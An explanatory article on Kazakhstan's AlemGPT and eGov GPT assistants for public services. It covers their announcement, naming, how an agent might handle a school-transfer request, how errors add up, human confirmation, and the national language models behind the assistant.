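# AlemGPT: Kazakhstan's AI Platform for Public Services

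## What Kazakhstan announced and what it builds on

AlemGPT is an artificial intelligence platform that the government of Kazakhstan developed for public services. A citizen or business is meant to describe a situation in ordinary language, and the software then finds the right service, helps with the application and follows it through to a result, all in one conversation. Zhaslan Madiyev, the deputy prime minister who also heads the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, announced on 6 January 2026 that his ministry was testing it. In April the government launched an assistant under another name, eGov GPT, which does much of what Madiyev had described. By then Kazakhstan had run a national e-government portal, eGov.kz, for twenty years, and people could already obtain about nine in ten public services online.

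### The meeting of 6 January 2026

Madiyev spoke at a government session chaired by Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov. Ministers were reporting on their plans for 2026, which President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev had declared the Year of Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence. AlemGPT was a small part of Madiyev's report. The official summary, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *By Presidential Instruction, Universal Access to High-Speed Internet Will Be Ensured*, has several paragraphs on village internet, a cable under the Caspian Sea, satellites and leaks of personal data, but only one line on AlemGPT, which states that the platform now exists. Madiyev also listed an AI assistant for citizens as already in place on eGov, so he was not presenting AlemGPT as the first.

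Tengrinews reported in *All public services to be moved to AlemGPT in Kazakhstan* that Madiyev said the ministry had developed the platform, was already testing it, and would use it to provide "full-cycle" services, from the initial request to the final result. Citizens and businesses would not have to switch between services, because the ministry would build the whole chain of delivery inside one platform. It would later develop AlemGPT into a fully fledged AI assistant.

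He also showed a slide, from which Tengrinews concluded that the ministry was preparing to replace navigation of the eGov website with a chat in which users describe their situation and the system suggests available services and helps them apply online. El.kz reported the same day, in *AI for public services* (2026), that AlemGPT would also help fill in and check the data, and might in future take account of a person's earlier requests. The ministry also planned to model its Public Service Centres, where people apply for and collect documents in person, on Apple's shops, with staff who help visitors with digital tasks instead of paperwork.

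Madiyev's reported remarks about testing AlemGPT include no number of testers, list of services or results. An earlier project gives some idea of how the ministry tests its systems. Dmitry Mun, a vice-minister, told Astana Hub, the state-backed technology park, that staff at Public Service Centres were asking the ministry's first agent for public services hundreds of questions a day to find the areas where it did badly. It is unclear whether AlemGPT was tested the same way in January. Yuz.uz, an Uzbek news site relaying a report by mir24.tv, wrote that artificial intelligence would probably take over the e-government system by the end of February. That did not happen, and in mid-April the government's own portal still described AlemGPT as under test.

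"Full-cycle" ("end-to-end" in some English texts) describes the service from the citizen's side. A platform can carry an application from request to result while an official still approves or refuses it, and Madiyev did not say in January that software would make the decisions. He also gave no date by which every service would move to the platform, despite what the Tengrinews headline suggests. Mun presented an early version covering only 35 public services at the Digital Qazaqstan forum in Shymkent around the start of April, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Digital Qazaqstan 2026*.

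At the January session, Bektenov complained that too few digital products are of broad practical use and demanded that companies carry prototypes through to real-world use, according to the official account, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Year of Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence in Kazakhstan*. He instructed the public sector to use AI to revise established processes, not merely automate them. Adding a chat window in front of the same forms and certificates would not meet that standard.

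### What a language model, an agent and a multi-agent system are

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. With enough training, it can answer questions, summarise documents and write drafts. Kazakhstan's government was using such models before it announced AlemGPT. In eOtinish, the state's online system for petitions and complaints, language models summarise citizens' appeals for officials. According to eGov.kz's *The e-Government portal*, several ministries have piloted this since May 2025 on more than 65,000 appeals. But a model by itself only produces text, so it cannot open a population register or submit a form.

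An agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps, such as looking up a record or filling in an application, and carries them out by operating other software. Ukrainian officials make the same distinction between an agent and a chatbot when describing their government assistant in the OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies. They say a user who writes that she needs an income certificate gets the certificate, whereas a chatbot would only answer her question. El.kz's *How 50 AI agents to transform the lives of Kazakhstanis by 2027* (2026) reports a Kazakh example that Mun gave in Shymkent. A parent says aloud that a child needs to change schools, and the agent selects the options, gets the necessary data and asks the parent to confirm with a biometric check.

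A multi-agent system coordinates several agents with different tasks to complete one request. One might identify which service the parent needs, a second might fetch the family's records, and a third might check the finished form.

It is unclear what "multi-agent" meant for AlemGPT, since Madiyev's reported remarks do not cover how many agents it has or how they divide the work. The ministry gave a fuller description a month later in a written reply to a news site, which El.kz published in *AlemGPT and national language models* (2026). It described AlemGPT as a system that accompanies a citizen through every stage of obtaining a service by analysing the request, exchanging data with government information systems and processing applications automatically. The ministry said that AlemGPT was not an ordinary chatbot and should eventually become the single AI interface between people and the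 state. These tasks suit AI agents, but either a single agent or several could carry them out.

In Shymkent, Mun described a wider ecosystem of more than 50 agents, with AlemGPT at its head. In the same speech he mentioned an "AI therapist" on trial in 38 clinics and new legal and tax consultants. In this description, AlemGPT is more like a front desk for many separate tools than a team working on one application. Astana Hub had earlier reported a plan to develop 50 agents by the end of 2026, while Mun in April spoke of the next two years. Yet the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Поручения Президента по цифровизации* (2026) ("The President's Instructions on Digitalisation"), a review dated 11 April, reports that ministries already use more than 50 agents for jobs such as scanning satellite images for flood risks. These are probably not the same 50. The review also applies the word "multi-agent"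 to eGov AI, the older assistant in the state's mobile app, so that label distinguishes AlemGPT less than its promise to complete services rather than explain them.

### Twenty years of eGov

That promise depends on systems the state has been building since a presidential decree of November 2004 set up its first e-government programme. When the portal eGov.kz opened on 12 April 2006, people could read about public services there but not obtain them. *Digitalization of Kazakhstan* (2026), eGov.kz's article for the portal's twentieth anniversary, describes how the state then put its first services online, added payments, and later combined procedures that belong to one event in a person's life. Parents can now register a birth on the portal and in the same process apply for benefits and a place in kindergarten. For that one event, this is already close to a full-cycle service, and building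 it did not require a language model. It did require infrastructure that an agent also needs to fetch records and file applications: state databases, a national certification authority for electronic signatures, and the e-government gateway, through which government systems exchange data.

The government then extended services to phones, releasing a first app, mGov, in 2012 and replacing it with eGov Mobile on 2 October 2019. The government introduced biometric identification in 2020, and during the pandemic the portal became the main channel between citizens and the state. By the end of 2025 more than 11.7 million people were using the app, according to *2025 results* on GOV.KZ, the government's website. The catalogue of services also grew, from 740 in the state register, according to an older GOV.KZ page from the mGov years, to more than 1,300 in the anniversary article, though the state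 may have changed how it counts them.

This is a strong record by international standards. The United Nations ranked Kazakhstan 24th of 193 countries in its 2024 e-government survey and 16th in the 2026 edition, as Ahn (2026) noted in *Kazakhstan Should Test eGov GPT in Kazakh and Russian*, an opinion article in The Astana Times. The survey assesses online services, infrastructure and people's capacity to use them, not how well an AI assistant works.

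The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development and National Information Technologies JSC (NITEC), a state company, do most of the work. In August 2025 the ministry, already headed by Madiyev, was still called the Ministry of Digital Development, Innovations and Aerospace Industry. In its April review the government described the ministry as both the regulator and the technological operator of the state's digital transformation, so it helps run the systems it oversees. NITEC, which dates from 2000, operates the e-government infrastructure and builds the new assistant. According to GOV.KZ, it is responsible for keeping eGov.kz and similar portals running without interruption.

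Even with nine in ten services online, citizens face long chains of requests for more than 400 services across 20 systems, and businesses face 600 services across more than 10, according to Azamat Baimen, NITEC's managing director for marketing and strategy. The figures come from Marabai's *This country's AI-driven government overhaul is starting to pay off*, which Euronews published in May 2026 under the label "In partnership with", its mark for sponsored material. They are a marketing executive's figures for his own company's product, and they add up to about 1,000 services, compared with the portal's count of 1,300. They may well be right under some definition, but Baimen did not give one.

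The underlying complaint is easier to accept than the arithmetic. A person needs only one or two of the 400 services, but has to know which ones and what the state calls them. In August 2026, Madiyev said that citizens previously had to work out for themselves which agency to approach, which form to fill in and which certificates to collect, as Тастанова (2026) reported in *Незримый ассистент* ("The Invisible Assistant"), an article in the newspaper *Vremya*.

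The state had already tried more limited fixes. Its August 2025 update to eGov Mobile added a better search and a catalogue of "real-life situations", such as replacing lost documents or getting a driving licence. Users answer a short questionnaire to get a personal list of steps, and can retake it if the first answer does not help. The update also introduced eGov AI, which addresses the same difficulty through chat. Users of the catalogue or eGov AI still have to carry out the steps themselves.

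### eGov AI, AlemGPT, eGov GPT and "alem.gpt"

Officials have used at least four names for AI assistants in this field since February 2024, sometimes for overlapping things. In order of appearance:

- **February 2024, eGov AI.** Bagdat Mussin, then the digital minister, announced a project to create a Kazakh counterpart to ChatGPT and bring it into government services. Nazarbayev University's *Kazakhstan Plans to Introduce Artificial Intelligence into Government Services* (2024) has the name as "Egov AI".
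- **14 August 2025, eGov AI.** The assistant appeared in eGov Mobile. It explains in plain language what to do and directs the user to the right section or service, according to eGov.kz's *New version of the eGov Mobile application is now available* (2025). By December there were several versions: slides on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, show one for Kazakh speakers and another inside ChatGPT.
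- **6 January 2026, AlemGPT.** Madiyev announced the tests.
- **13 April 2026, AlemGPT and eGov AI.** In its anniversary article eGov.kz listed the two as separate tools, with AlemGPT still under test. Mun had made the same distinction in Shymkent, where he spoke of the consultant in eGov Mobile as already working.
- **April 2026, eGov GPT.** The government launched this assistant, which selects and processes services from a written description of the user's situation. The launch month comes from Madiyev's report to a session in August, in the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *All State Bodies of Kazakhstan Transferred to Unified QazTech Development Platform*.
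- **23 October 2026, "alem.gpt".** The ministry used this spelling when it showed a self-service centre to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. It described alem.gpt as the assistant at the heart of the centre, in GOV.KZ's *NVIDIA Founder and CEO Visits Astana for the First Time* (2026).

No official is known to have said that AlemGPT became eGov GPT, but the evidence supports a fairly strong inference that it did. In January Madiyev promised a platform that would take a request through to its final result and grow into an assistant for all services. In August he said that eGov GPT works out which service a person needs, prepares the application and sees the matter through, and he has since said that it should become a universal assistant for dealings between citizens and the state. This is the same plan in nearly the same words. The number of services is also consistent, with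 35 under AlemGPT in spring and 50 under eGov GPT in August. *AI E-Government in Kazakhstan Expands Into Jobs and Benefits* (Pokidaev, 2026) treated eGov GPT as the system the government had been testing earlier in the year, though this is a journalist's interpretation, not an official's. In October the ministry put "alem.gpt" at the centre of a self-service office, and the August report describes terminals with eGov GPT in the same place.

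Some details fit less well with a simple change of name. Pokidaev reported that Madiyev's usage figure for eGov GPT covered its first four months. Counting back from 11 August puts the launch at about 11 April, yet two days later eGov.kz was still describing AlemGPT as under test. "Four months" may be a round number, or the portal's staff may have written their article earlier. The names may also refer to different layers, with AlemGPT as the underlying platform and eGov GPT as the product that citizens see. The ministry's February reply gives some support to this second reading, since it described AlemGPT as a foundation for assistants within eGov and for analytical tools for officials. This reading would also explain why the older name was still in use in May, when Baimen told Euronews about AlemGPT, and again in October. Either way, eGov GPT is very likely the public form of what the ministry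 was testing in January, but it is unclear whether "AlemGPT" is a discarded name or the name of the underlying platform.

Writers often confuse AlemGPT with AlemLLM. AlemLLM is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, and its developers adapted it to Kazakhstan's laws and official paperwork. AlemGPT is the platform around a model, with the agents, the connections to government systems and the chat. In a single February article, El.kz first described AlemGPT as a multi-agent platform and later called it a "national language model". The names are easy to confuse because the state also uses *Alem*, Kazakh for "world", for an AI centre (alem.ai), a supercomputer (Alem.Cloud) and a group of satellites (ALEM View), while most people know the letters GPT from OpenAI's language models. Rostislav Konyashkin, the first vice-minister, has said that eGov GPT can use several language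 models, including AlemLLM, so the ministry could change the model behind the assistant without changing what citizens see on the screen.

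## How a request becomes a completed service

Parents in Kazakhstan could transfer a child to another school online more than a year before Madiyev announced AlemGPT. eGov.kz (2024) described the steps when the service opened that August. A parent signed in, went to the education section, selected "Acceptance of documents for transferring children between schools", filled in the fields, signed with a digital signature and later checked the result in a personal account. Parents could choose any school, in or outside their neighbourhood, and no longer had to supply paper certificates or the pupil's file.

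In the example Mun gave in Shymkent, one spoken sentence from the parent replaces most of this. It is unclear whether the 50 services eGov GPT offered by August included school transfers. Officials have described most of the steps such a request would take but few of the mechanisms, so outsiders have to infer the mechanisms from how developers usually build agents.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Official account or inference |
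|---|---|---|---|
| The parent speaks or types | A sentence about changing schools | Text for the model | Mun described spoken requests; conversion to text is an inference |
| The system identifies the service | That text | One service from the state's catalogue | Madiyev described the step, not the method |
| It fetches the data | The parent's identity and the chosen service | Records on the child and the family's address | Mun mentioned access to data; the particular records are an inference |
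| It offers options | The records and the parent's wishes | A list of schools | Mun described it |
| It fills in the application | The chosen school and the records | A draft application | Madiyev described it |
| The parent confirms | The draft | A signed application | Mun mentioned biometrics; the link to a digital signature is an inference |
| The school replies | The signed application | A notice of transfer, or a refusal with reasons | The rules of the existing service describe it |

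Mun mentioned the options before the data, but an agent probably needs at least the family's address before it can suggest schools nearby.

### From a sentence to a service

If the parent speaks, software first has to turn the recording into text. Konyashkin, whom Ahn cites, has said that the platform works in Kazakh, Russian and English and handles the mixed phrasing people use in daily life. Transcription errors are most likely in names and numbers. Many schools go by a number, and the Russian words for 12 (*dvenadtsat*) and 19 (*devyatnadtsat*) are easy to confuse. A parent will easily catch the mistake if the screen shows the transcribed sentence, but otherwise may not notice it until a list of schools appears.

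The language model then has to match the text to a service. Madiyev's examples, as Тастанова reported, were a person who needs to register an address and a parent whose child starts school this year. School requests can be ambiguous. Kazakhstan's Ministry of Education and Science (2018), in *On approval of the Model Rules for Admission to studies*, treats enrolment and transfer as separate services and sets a deadline of 15 August for pupils applying to enter the tenth grade. A parent who says "my daughter is going to a new school in September" could be in any of these situations. A well-built agent would ask which grade the girl is entering and whether she already attends a school, because a guess would look reasonable on the screen even if it were wrong.

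The assistant also has to recognise requests it cannot handle. In August, its 50 services accounted for about 30% of citizens' requests, according to *eGov GPT Expansion Advances Kazakhstan's Digital Government Push* (Abuova, 2026). If people brought the assistant the same mix of requests they bring to the state as a whole, the right reply to about 70% of them would have been that the service was not available there. People who choose a chat assistant probably bring a different mix, but a model that always picks the nearest match from its list would still send many of them to the wrong service.

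Once the assistant has identified a service, it needs the rules for it. A language model learns some law in training, but it may reproduce an old version or invent a requirement. Developers therefore usually add retrieval. They split official texts into short passages and store each one with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a request comes in, software converts it into numbers in the same way, finds the closest passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then bases its reply on those passages instead of on what it learned in training. The ministry has not published how eGov GPT looks up rules, but retrieval very likely plays a part.

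Retrieval fails when the software finds the wrong passage or only part of the right one. The admission rules allow transfers only in the school holidays, except after a court decision or when the family is moving to another locality or leaving the country. If the software found this rule without its exceptions, the assistant would tell a family moving from Shymkent to Astana in October to wait for the holidays. The parents would have no reason to doubt the answer, and they may never speak to a school secretary, who would notice the mistake at once.

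Outdated texts cause the same kind of trouble. The ministry changed its rules on transfers in 2020, 2021 and 2023. It must inform NITEC, the operator of the e-government infrastructure, within three working days of registering a change, but someone at NITEC still has to replace the old passage.

### Records, schools and the form

The model fetches the child's records through tool calling, which lets it operate other software. Developers give the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. One function might look up a parent's children, and another might search for schools by district, grade and language of instruction. To use one, the model writes a short structured request with the inputs filled in. Ordinary software reads the request, checks that the user is allowed to see the data, runs the function and returns the result as text. The model then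 uses the result to choose the next step.

The model never opens a database itself, which gives NITEC a good deal of control. The surrounding software can limit the agent to one family's records, reject a grade that does not exist and block any submission until the parent has signed. However, it cannot detect that the agent has selected the older child when the parent meant the younger one.

The records travel through the e-government gateway, and they can already be wrong when they reach the model. If the family has moved without registering its new address, the agent will suggest schools near the old one. A more awkward failure occurs when a database returns nothing and the model fills the gap with something plausible. Developers can largely prevent this by copying names, dates and identity numbers directly from the record into the form instead of having the model retype them. There is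 no published information on whether eGov GPT works this way.

The agent then offers schools. The existing online service already shows each school's language of instruction, and a chat could add a comparison or a follow-up question. But a chat also shows fewer schools than a searchable list, and a parent cannot notice a school that the agent left out. This is most likely to hurt families whose best choice is outside their neighbourhood, because eGov.kz built its search around the parent's registered address. A school must also refuse an application if its classes are full, and officials have not said whether the agent has access to vacancy data.

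Filling in the form is probably the easiest part, since the portal asks for only one document, the application itself. According to El.kz, AlemGPT should also check the data. How reliable that check is depends on what performs it. Ordinary software can reliably check whether a birth date fits a grade. A second language model can look for subtler problems, such as a reason for transfer that does not match what the parent said earlier, but it may repeat the first model's misunderstanding.

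A mistake made before the form is submitted wastes some of the parent's time, but one in the submitted form can do more harm. The older assistant, eGov AI, stops at the second of the seven steps, where people "get routed to the right government service", in the words of NITEC's *National Artificial Intelligence Platform*. If eGov AI gives a wrong answer, the parent can check it, ignore it or ask again. A submitted application creates a record in the applicant's name and gives a school something to act on, and places at another school may fill in the meantime.

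Users may not see much difference between answering a question and submitting an application. Birbayeva (2026) reported in *Kazakhstan Makes 50 Government Services Available Through eGov GPT* that Konyashkin told people they could talk to eGov GPT as they would to ChatGPT and receive government services. Submitting can also fail in ways that answering cannot. Suppose the agent sends the form and the connection drops before a reply arrives. If the agent tries again, the school may receive two applications. If it gives up, it may tell the parent that nothing went through when the school already has the form. Programmers normally deal with this by giving each application a unique number, so that the receiving system can detect a repeat.

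### Confirmation and the school's reply

Mun said the agent would ask the parent to confirm "via biometrics". The official page for the existing service, eGov.kz's *How to get the service online*, does not mention biometrics. Parents sign there with a digital signature or a password sent by text message. The agent would most likely use the phone's own face or fingerprint recognition. According to gov.kz's *eGov mobile app*, eGov Mobile users can link their digital signature to that recognition and to a four-digit PIN. The parent would then use their face or fingerprint to unlock the signature and sign the application.

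Mun may instead have meant the state's own biometric identification. The difference matters for security because a phone accepts any face or finger that its owner has added, and the PIN works for anyone who knows it. Comparison with a photograph in a state register would tie the confirmation to one person. Both checks address who is confirming, but neither provides evidence that the person has read the form.

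How well confirmation prevents mistakes therefore depends on what the screen shows the parent. The notice that parents receive after a successful transfer contains the child's full name and date of birth, the grade, the language of instruction, and the school's telephone number and addresses. A parent who saw these details before signing would easily notice the wrong child or school, but would catch very few errors if the screen only asked whether to submit a transfer request. The ministry has not published what the screen shows.

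After the signature, the school decides. It sends either a notice of transfer, digitally signed by its authorised representative, or a refusal that states the grounds. The admission rules give two grounds for refusal, full classes and a missed deadline. A refusal also completes the "full-cycle" service. The share of applications that schools accept is a poor measure of how well the agent works, because a school can refuse an application that the agent handled correctly, and a school with room can accept one that the agent should have sent elsewhere.

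A parent who disagrees has options that do not depend on the assistant. The 2024 service lets applicants withdraw an application, and a family that a school turns away can go to the local education authority. Mistakes in this service can therefore usually be corrected, though a family that loses a place in a full class may not get it back. Pokidaev similarly distinguished a chatbot that suggests the wrong service from an algorithm that misjudges whether someone qualifies for a benefit, which is a far more serious error.

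### One agent or several

The ministry has not published how many agents handle a request, how they divide the work or how they pass information to each other. Mun's speech in Shymkent suggested a single entry point to many separate tools. He had already said that people would be able to choose among AI agents in eGov Mobile, Astana Hub reported, which suggests a menu of separate assistants more than a team. The slides from December 2025 on the ITU's website include a map of planned agents that names about a dozen, among them a tax consultant, an adviser on consular matters and an assistant for teachers, but none that handles school transfers. By November 2026 the government had told central bodies to stop building their own agents for citizens unless they connect them to eGov GPT, according to Ahn.

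The clues best fit a hub design, in which one assistant receives every request and passes some to a specialist on the subject, but this is a guess. The design matters because researchers have found that how agents divide a task strongly affects how often they fail.

Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 records of multi-agent systems running on seven popular frameworks. Experts first read 150 of the records closely and sorted the failures into 14 types, and they agreed well with one another when they applied the list. The three broad groups are faults in the system's design, agents that misunderstand or ignore one another, and poor checking of the result. These types of failure also apply to public services, though their frequencies may not be used to predict how often they would occur there, since most of the tasks were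 programming and mathematics. In one type, an agent fails to pass on a relevant fact. In a school transfer, the agent that talks to the parent might learn that the family is moving to another city but not tell the agent that fills in the form. The school would then refuse an October application that the rules allow.

Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues (2025) tested the value of teams more directly in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, comparing single agents with four kinds of teams of agents across 180 combinations of team, model and task. When a task could be split into parallel parts, as in financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. When each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. Errors also spread more when agents worked separately than when a coordinator checked their output.

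A school transfer is the second, sequential sort of task. The form can't be filled in until the parent has picked a school, and schools can't be suggested until the grade is known. The finding is therefore evidence against splitting one application among many agents, but it is little evidence against a hub that hands the whole application to a single specialist. It is also not decisive, because the sequential tasks came from a planning game, which is very different from a government form, and newer models may coordinate better.

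### How errors add up

Whether one agent or five carry out the steps, mistakes accumulate along the way. Suppose that each of the five steps before the parent's confirmation goes right 97% of the time, and that a slip at any one of them spoils the application. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five go right is 0.97 multiplied by itself five times:

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.86

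About 86% of the forms are right when they reach the parent, so 141 out of 1,000 parents would see a wrong form. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, about 77% of the forms would be right and 226 parents would see a wrong one. To get 99% of the forms right, each step would need to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

These rates are illustrative because the ministry has published none for the separate steps. The accuracy figures for eGov AI can't be used instead because, as Ahn points out, the testers checked only its answers, while eGov GPT also prepares applications. The steps are also unlikely to be equally reliable. Madiyev said in August that a rebuilt online service for enrolling first-graders had processed more than 365,000 applications without a failure, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's office reported. He was describing the technical reliability of ordinary software. If the software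 that an agent uses is as reliable, most of the errors will come from the steps that involve language: hearing the request, choosing the service and applying the rules.

Errors in the five steps are almost certainly not independent, but if each step is right 97% of the time, the share of correct forms must still fall between 85% and 97%. It is 85% if no two errors ever affect the same request, because the five 3% error rates then add up to 15%, and 97% if all the errors affect the same requests. Assuming independence gives 86%, close to the bottom of that range, so the simple multiplication is, if anything, pessimistic. If 97% is instead the success rate of each step when all the earlier steps have gone right, the product is exact and doesn't require independence.

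The multiplication doesn't show who gets the wrong forms. If 80% of requests are easy and each step succeeds on them 99% of the time, while 20% are hard and each step succeeds 89% of the time, the average per step is still 97%, and about 87% of all forms come out right. But the easy group gets a correct form 95% of the time and the hard group only 56% of the time. The hard group might be people who mix Kazakh and Russian in one sentence, or families with unusual custody arrangements. A single accuracy figure for the whole country could look respectable even if the assistant failed nearly half of the hard group.

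Tests that repeat the same task show this unevenness. One is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn, Razavi and colleagues, 2024), now a common test of customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline, and the agent under test has tools and a written policy it must follow. At the end, software compares the database with what it should contain, so an agent that changes the wrong order fails even if the conversation was polite. *τ-bench* runs each task several times and measures how often the agent succeeds on every attempt.

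GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt. When it attempted each task eight times, it succeeded every time on only about 25% of them. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the second figure would have been about 2% (0.61 to the eighth power). The gap between 2% and 25% means that the agent completed some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

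GPT-4o is long out of date, and current models do much better on such tasks, but their consistency has improved more slowly than their accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) measured 14 models on two sets of tasks, one from τ-bench, and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Inconsistency is an annoyance in a shop, but it matters more in a public service, which is supposed to treat like cases alike. Two parents who type the same sentence on the same day should get the same application.

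### What a confirmation screen or a member of staff changes

The five steps end with a draft that the parent still has to approve. This confirmation screen protects people from bad submissions even when it does not help them get the service. At 97% per step, the 1,000 requests produce 859 right forms and 141 wrong ones. If parents notice 60% of the wrong forms, they stop 85, and the other 56 go to a school. If the agent then corrects all 85, the share of requests that end in a right application rises from 86% to 94%. If it cannot correct them and the parents give up, that share stays at 86%, but only 56 families have a wrong application in the system instead of 141.

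The 60% is invented, and the real rate will vary widely with the kind of mistake. Parents know their child's name and probably the school they want, so they should catch nearly all errors in those. They will catch few errors in the choice of service or the reading of a rule, because they needed the assistant to tell them these things. Someone who has confirmed ten correct forms is also likely to read the eleventh less carefully, so confirmation may become less useful as the assistant improves. This is a greater worry for businesses, which submit many more forms. El.kz described a plan in which software would collect, check and file a company's reports, and people would only confirm them.

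Another weakness arises if the same model fills in the form and writes the summary that the parent reads. If the model enters the wrong grade in the form, the summary may still give the grade the parent expects. The simple remedy is to generate the summary directly from the form's fields, without using a model.

Asking people to act can introduce errors. *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong, Ray and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on telephone-support tasks in which the simulated customer also had to do things, such as change a setting on the phone. Agents did much worse on these tasks than when they could carry out every step themselves. A parent who has to find a digital signature and remember a PIN during a conversation is in a similar position to that customer.

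By contrast, a handover to staff can prevent an error before the parent sees the form. Suppose the assistant hands over the 150 requests out of 1,000 with the highest estimated uncertainty. If its uncertainty estimates are fairly accurate, these might include 94 of the 141 it would have got wrong and 56 it would have got right. If staff handle 98% of the 150 correctly, they produce 147 correct applications. The assistant completes the other 850 alone, 803 of them correctly. The total is 950 correct applications, or 95%, before any parent has checked anything.

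| Arrangement, per 1,000 requests | Right applications | Wrong applications sent | Stopped by the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 859 | 141 | 0 |
| Parent notices 60% of errors, agent corrects none | 859 | 56 | 85 |
| Parent notices 60% of errors, agent corrects all | 944 | 56 | 0 |
| 150 uncertain requests go to staff, no check by the parent | 950 | 50 | 0 |

Parents would probably catch fewer than 60% of the remaining 50 errors, because in most of those cases the assistant was wrong without any sign of doubt, and such a form tends to look convincing to the parent too. The calculation also depends on the assistant passing on the requests it is most likely to get wrong. If it passed on 150 requests at random, only about 21 of them would be ones it got wrong, and staff would spend most of their time on applications that needed no attention.

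In the new service centres, a handover would probably be simple because consultants work a few steps from the terminals. Ahn proposed that testers record whether the assistant sends visitors to a consultant when it should. It is less clear what happens to someone using a phone at home. The state's contact centre would be an obvious place to send them, since it already exists and must also be notified of changes to the admission rules. Officials are not known to have described such a link, or to have said whether the operator would see the conversation so far. If the operator could not see it, the parent would have to start again.

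Everyone will miss some errors, and the ministry will have to find them afterwards. The ITU slides list the logging of every operation among the requirements of Kazakhstan's law on artificial intelligence, so staff should be able to reconstruct what an agent did. But a log does not mark a well-formed application to the wrong school as a mistake. Schools also have to record the stage each application has reached in a state monitoring system. The ministry could use those records to check whether withdrawals and refusals for missed deadlines are more common among transfers prepared by eGov GPT or those that parents filled in on the portal. The comparison would be rough because the two groups of parents would differ, but it would measure what happened to the applications and require little new data.

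## The language models and computers behind the assistant

eGov GPT can call several language models, and how well it handles a request depends heavily on which one it uses. Ahn reports that Konyashkin named only AlemLLM, which he described as the country's main national model. The government's April review also describes eGov AI, the older assistant, as running on AlemLLM. eGov GPT therefore very likely uses AlemLLM for at least some requests.

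The other models are unknown. NITEC's website lists three national models, AlemLLM, KazLLM and Sherkala. NITEC's *Sovereign computing infrastructure* describes KazLLM as a model for government services, but this states its purpose and doesn't show that eGov GPT uses it. The Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence at Nazarbayev University, which made KazLLM, said in February that it did not know whether anyone was running the model in a working service (ISSAI, 2026).

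The ministry said in October that the assistant in its self-service centre uses "AI models", in the plural, that run on the state supercomputer Alem.Cloud, according to GOV.KZ. If all of eGov GPT's models run there, none of them can be the models behind ChatGPT or Gemini, which OpenAI and Google run on servers they control. They could still be foreign, because companies such as Meta and DeepSeek publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and anyone with enough hardware can download and run these models. eGov GPT most likely uses AlemLLM plus one or more downloadable models, but it is unclear whether those are national or foreign.

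### AlemLLM, KazLLM and Sherkala

Training a large model from scratch takes trillions of words and thousands of chips. Developers with less money usually start from a model someone else has trained. They continue its training on text in the language they care about, then fine-tune it on examples of questions with good answers. KazLLM and Sherkala were both built this way, and AlemLLM almost certainly was too.

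ISSAI built KazLLM between April and December 2024, at the government's request, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). ISSAI started from Llama 3.1, a model by the American company Meta, and trained it on more than 150 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Kazakh, Russian, English and Turkish. It collected 95% of this text from sources such as Kazakh websites, news articles and online libraries. It also translated good English texts into Kazakh and generated artificial examples for the fine-tuning. Nazarbayev University said the training took five months.

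The institute had 64 NVIDIA H100 chips, eight in each of eight servers. It said Meta used more than 16,000 to make Llama. During the project, ISSAI said that a single run through the full data took over a week on these servers and that larger models would take months. This left little room for experiments.

In December 2024, ISSAI gave Astana Hub a non-exclusive licence to KazLLM. Nobody has asked ISSAI to develop the model further since then, so the version on NITEC's list is probably still the 2024 one. Anyone else may download KazLLM for non-commercial purposes. ISSAI also belongs to a consortium that was working on another Kazakh language model in May 2026, as *Kazakhstanskaya Pravda* reported in *ИИ-решения для казахского языка* ("AI Solutions for the Kazakh Language").

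Sherkala, the smallest of the three, comes from the United Arab Emirates. Inception, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released it in 2025. They continued training the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 45.3 billion tokens, with 19.45 billion each in Kazakh and English and 6.4 billion in Russian and Turkish. *Sherkala-Chat* (2025) explains that the large share of English helps compensate for the shortage of good Kazakh text, since a model can carry over some of what it learns in one language to another. Middle East AI News' *Inception & MBZUAI unveil Kazakh LLM* reported that Sherkala beat the small version of KazLLM on several tests. NITEC recommends Sherkala where hardware is limited.

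AlemLLM is the largest model and has the least documentation. Astana Hub released it to the public in August 2025, according to The Astana Times' *AlemLLM Kazakh Language Model Now Publicly Available*. A week earlier, El.kz's *Kazakhstan unveils Kazakh-language AI model* (2025) had reported that it was created "on the YuAI Lightning platform" during a visit by Kai-Fu Lee. Lee founded the Chinese company 01.AI, which makes the model Yi-Lightning, so "YuAI Lightning" is very probably a garbled version of that name. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Astana Hub says it "customized" AlemLLM to give more helpful answers in Kazakh, with technical support from 01.AI.

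These details strongly suggest that AlemLLM was adapted from Yi-Lightning or a closely related model. Astana Hub names neither the base model nor the training data. It released AlemLLM under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, but lists research and development as the only intended use. The last monthly figure Hugging Face displayed was five downloads, which suggests that few outsiders have tested the model. That figure understates its use, since Astana Hub also offers AlemLLM to companies as an online service.

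### Mixture of experts and the memory it needs

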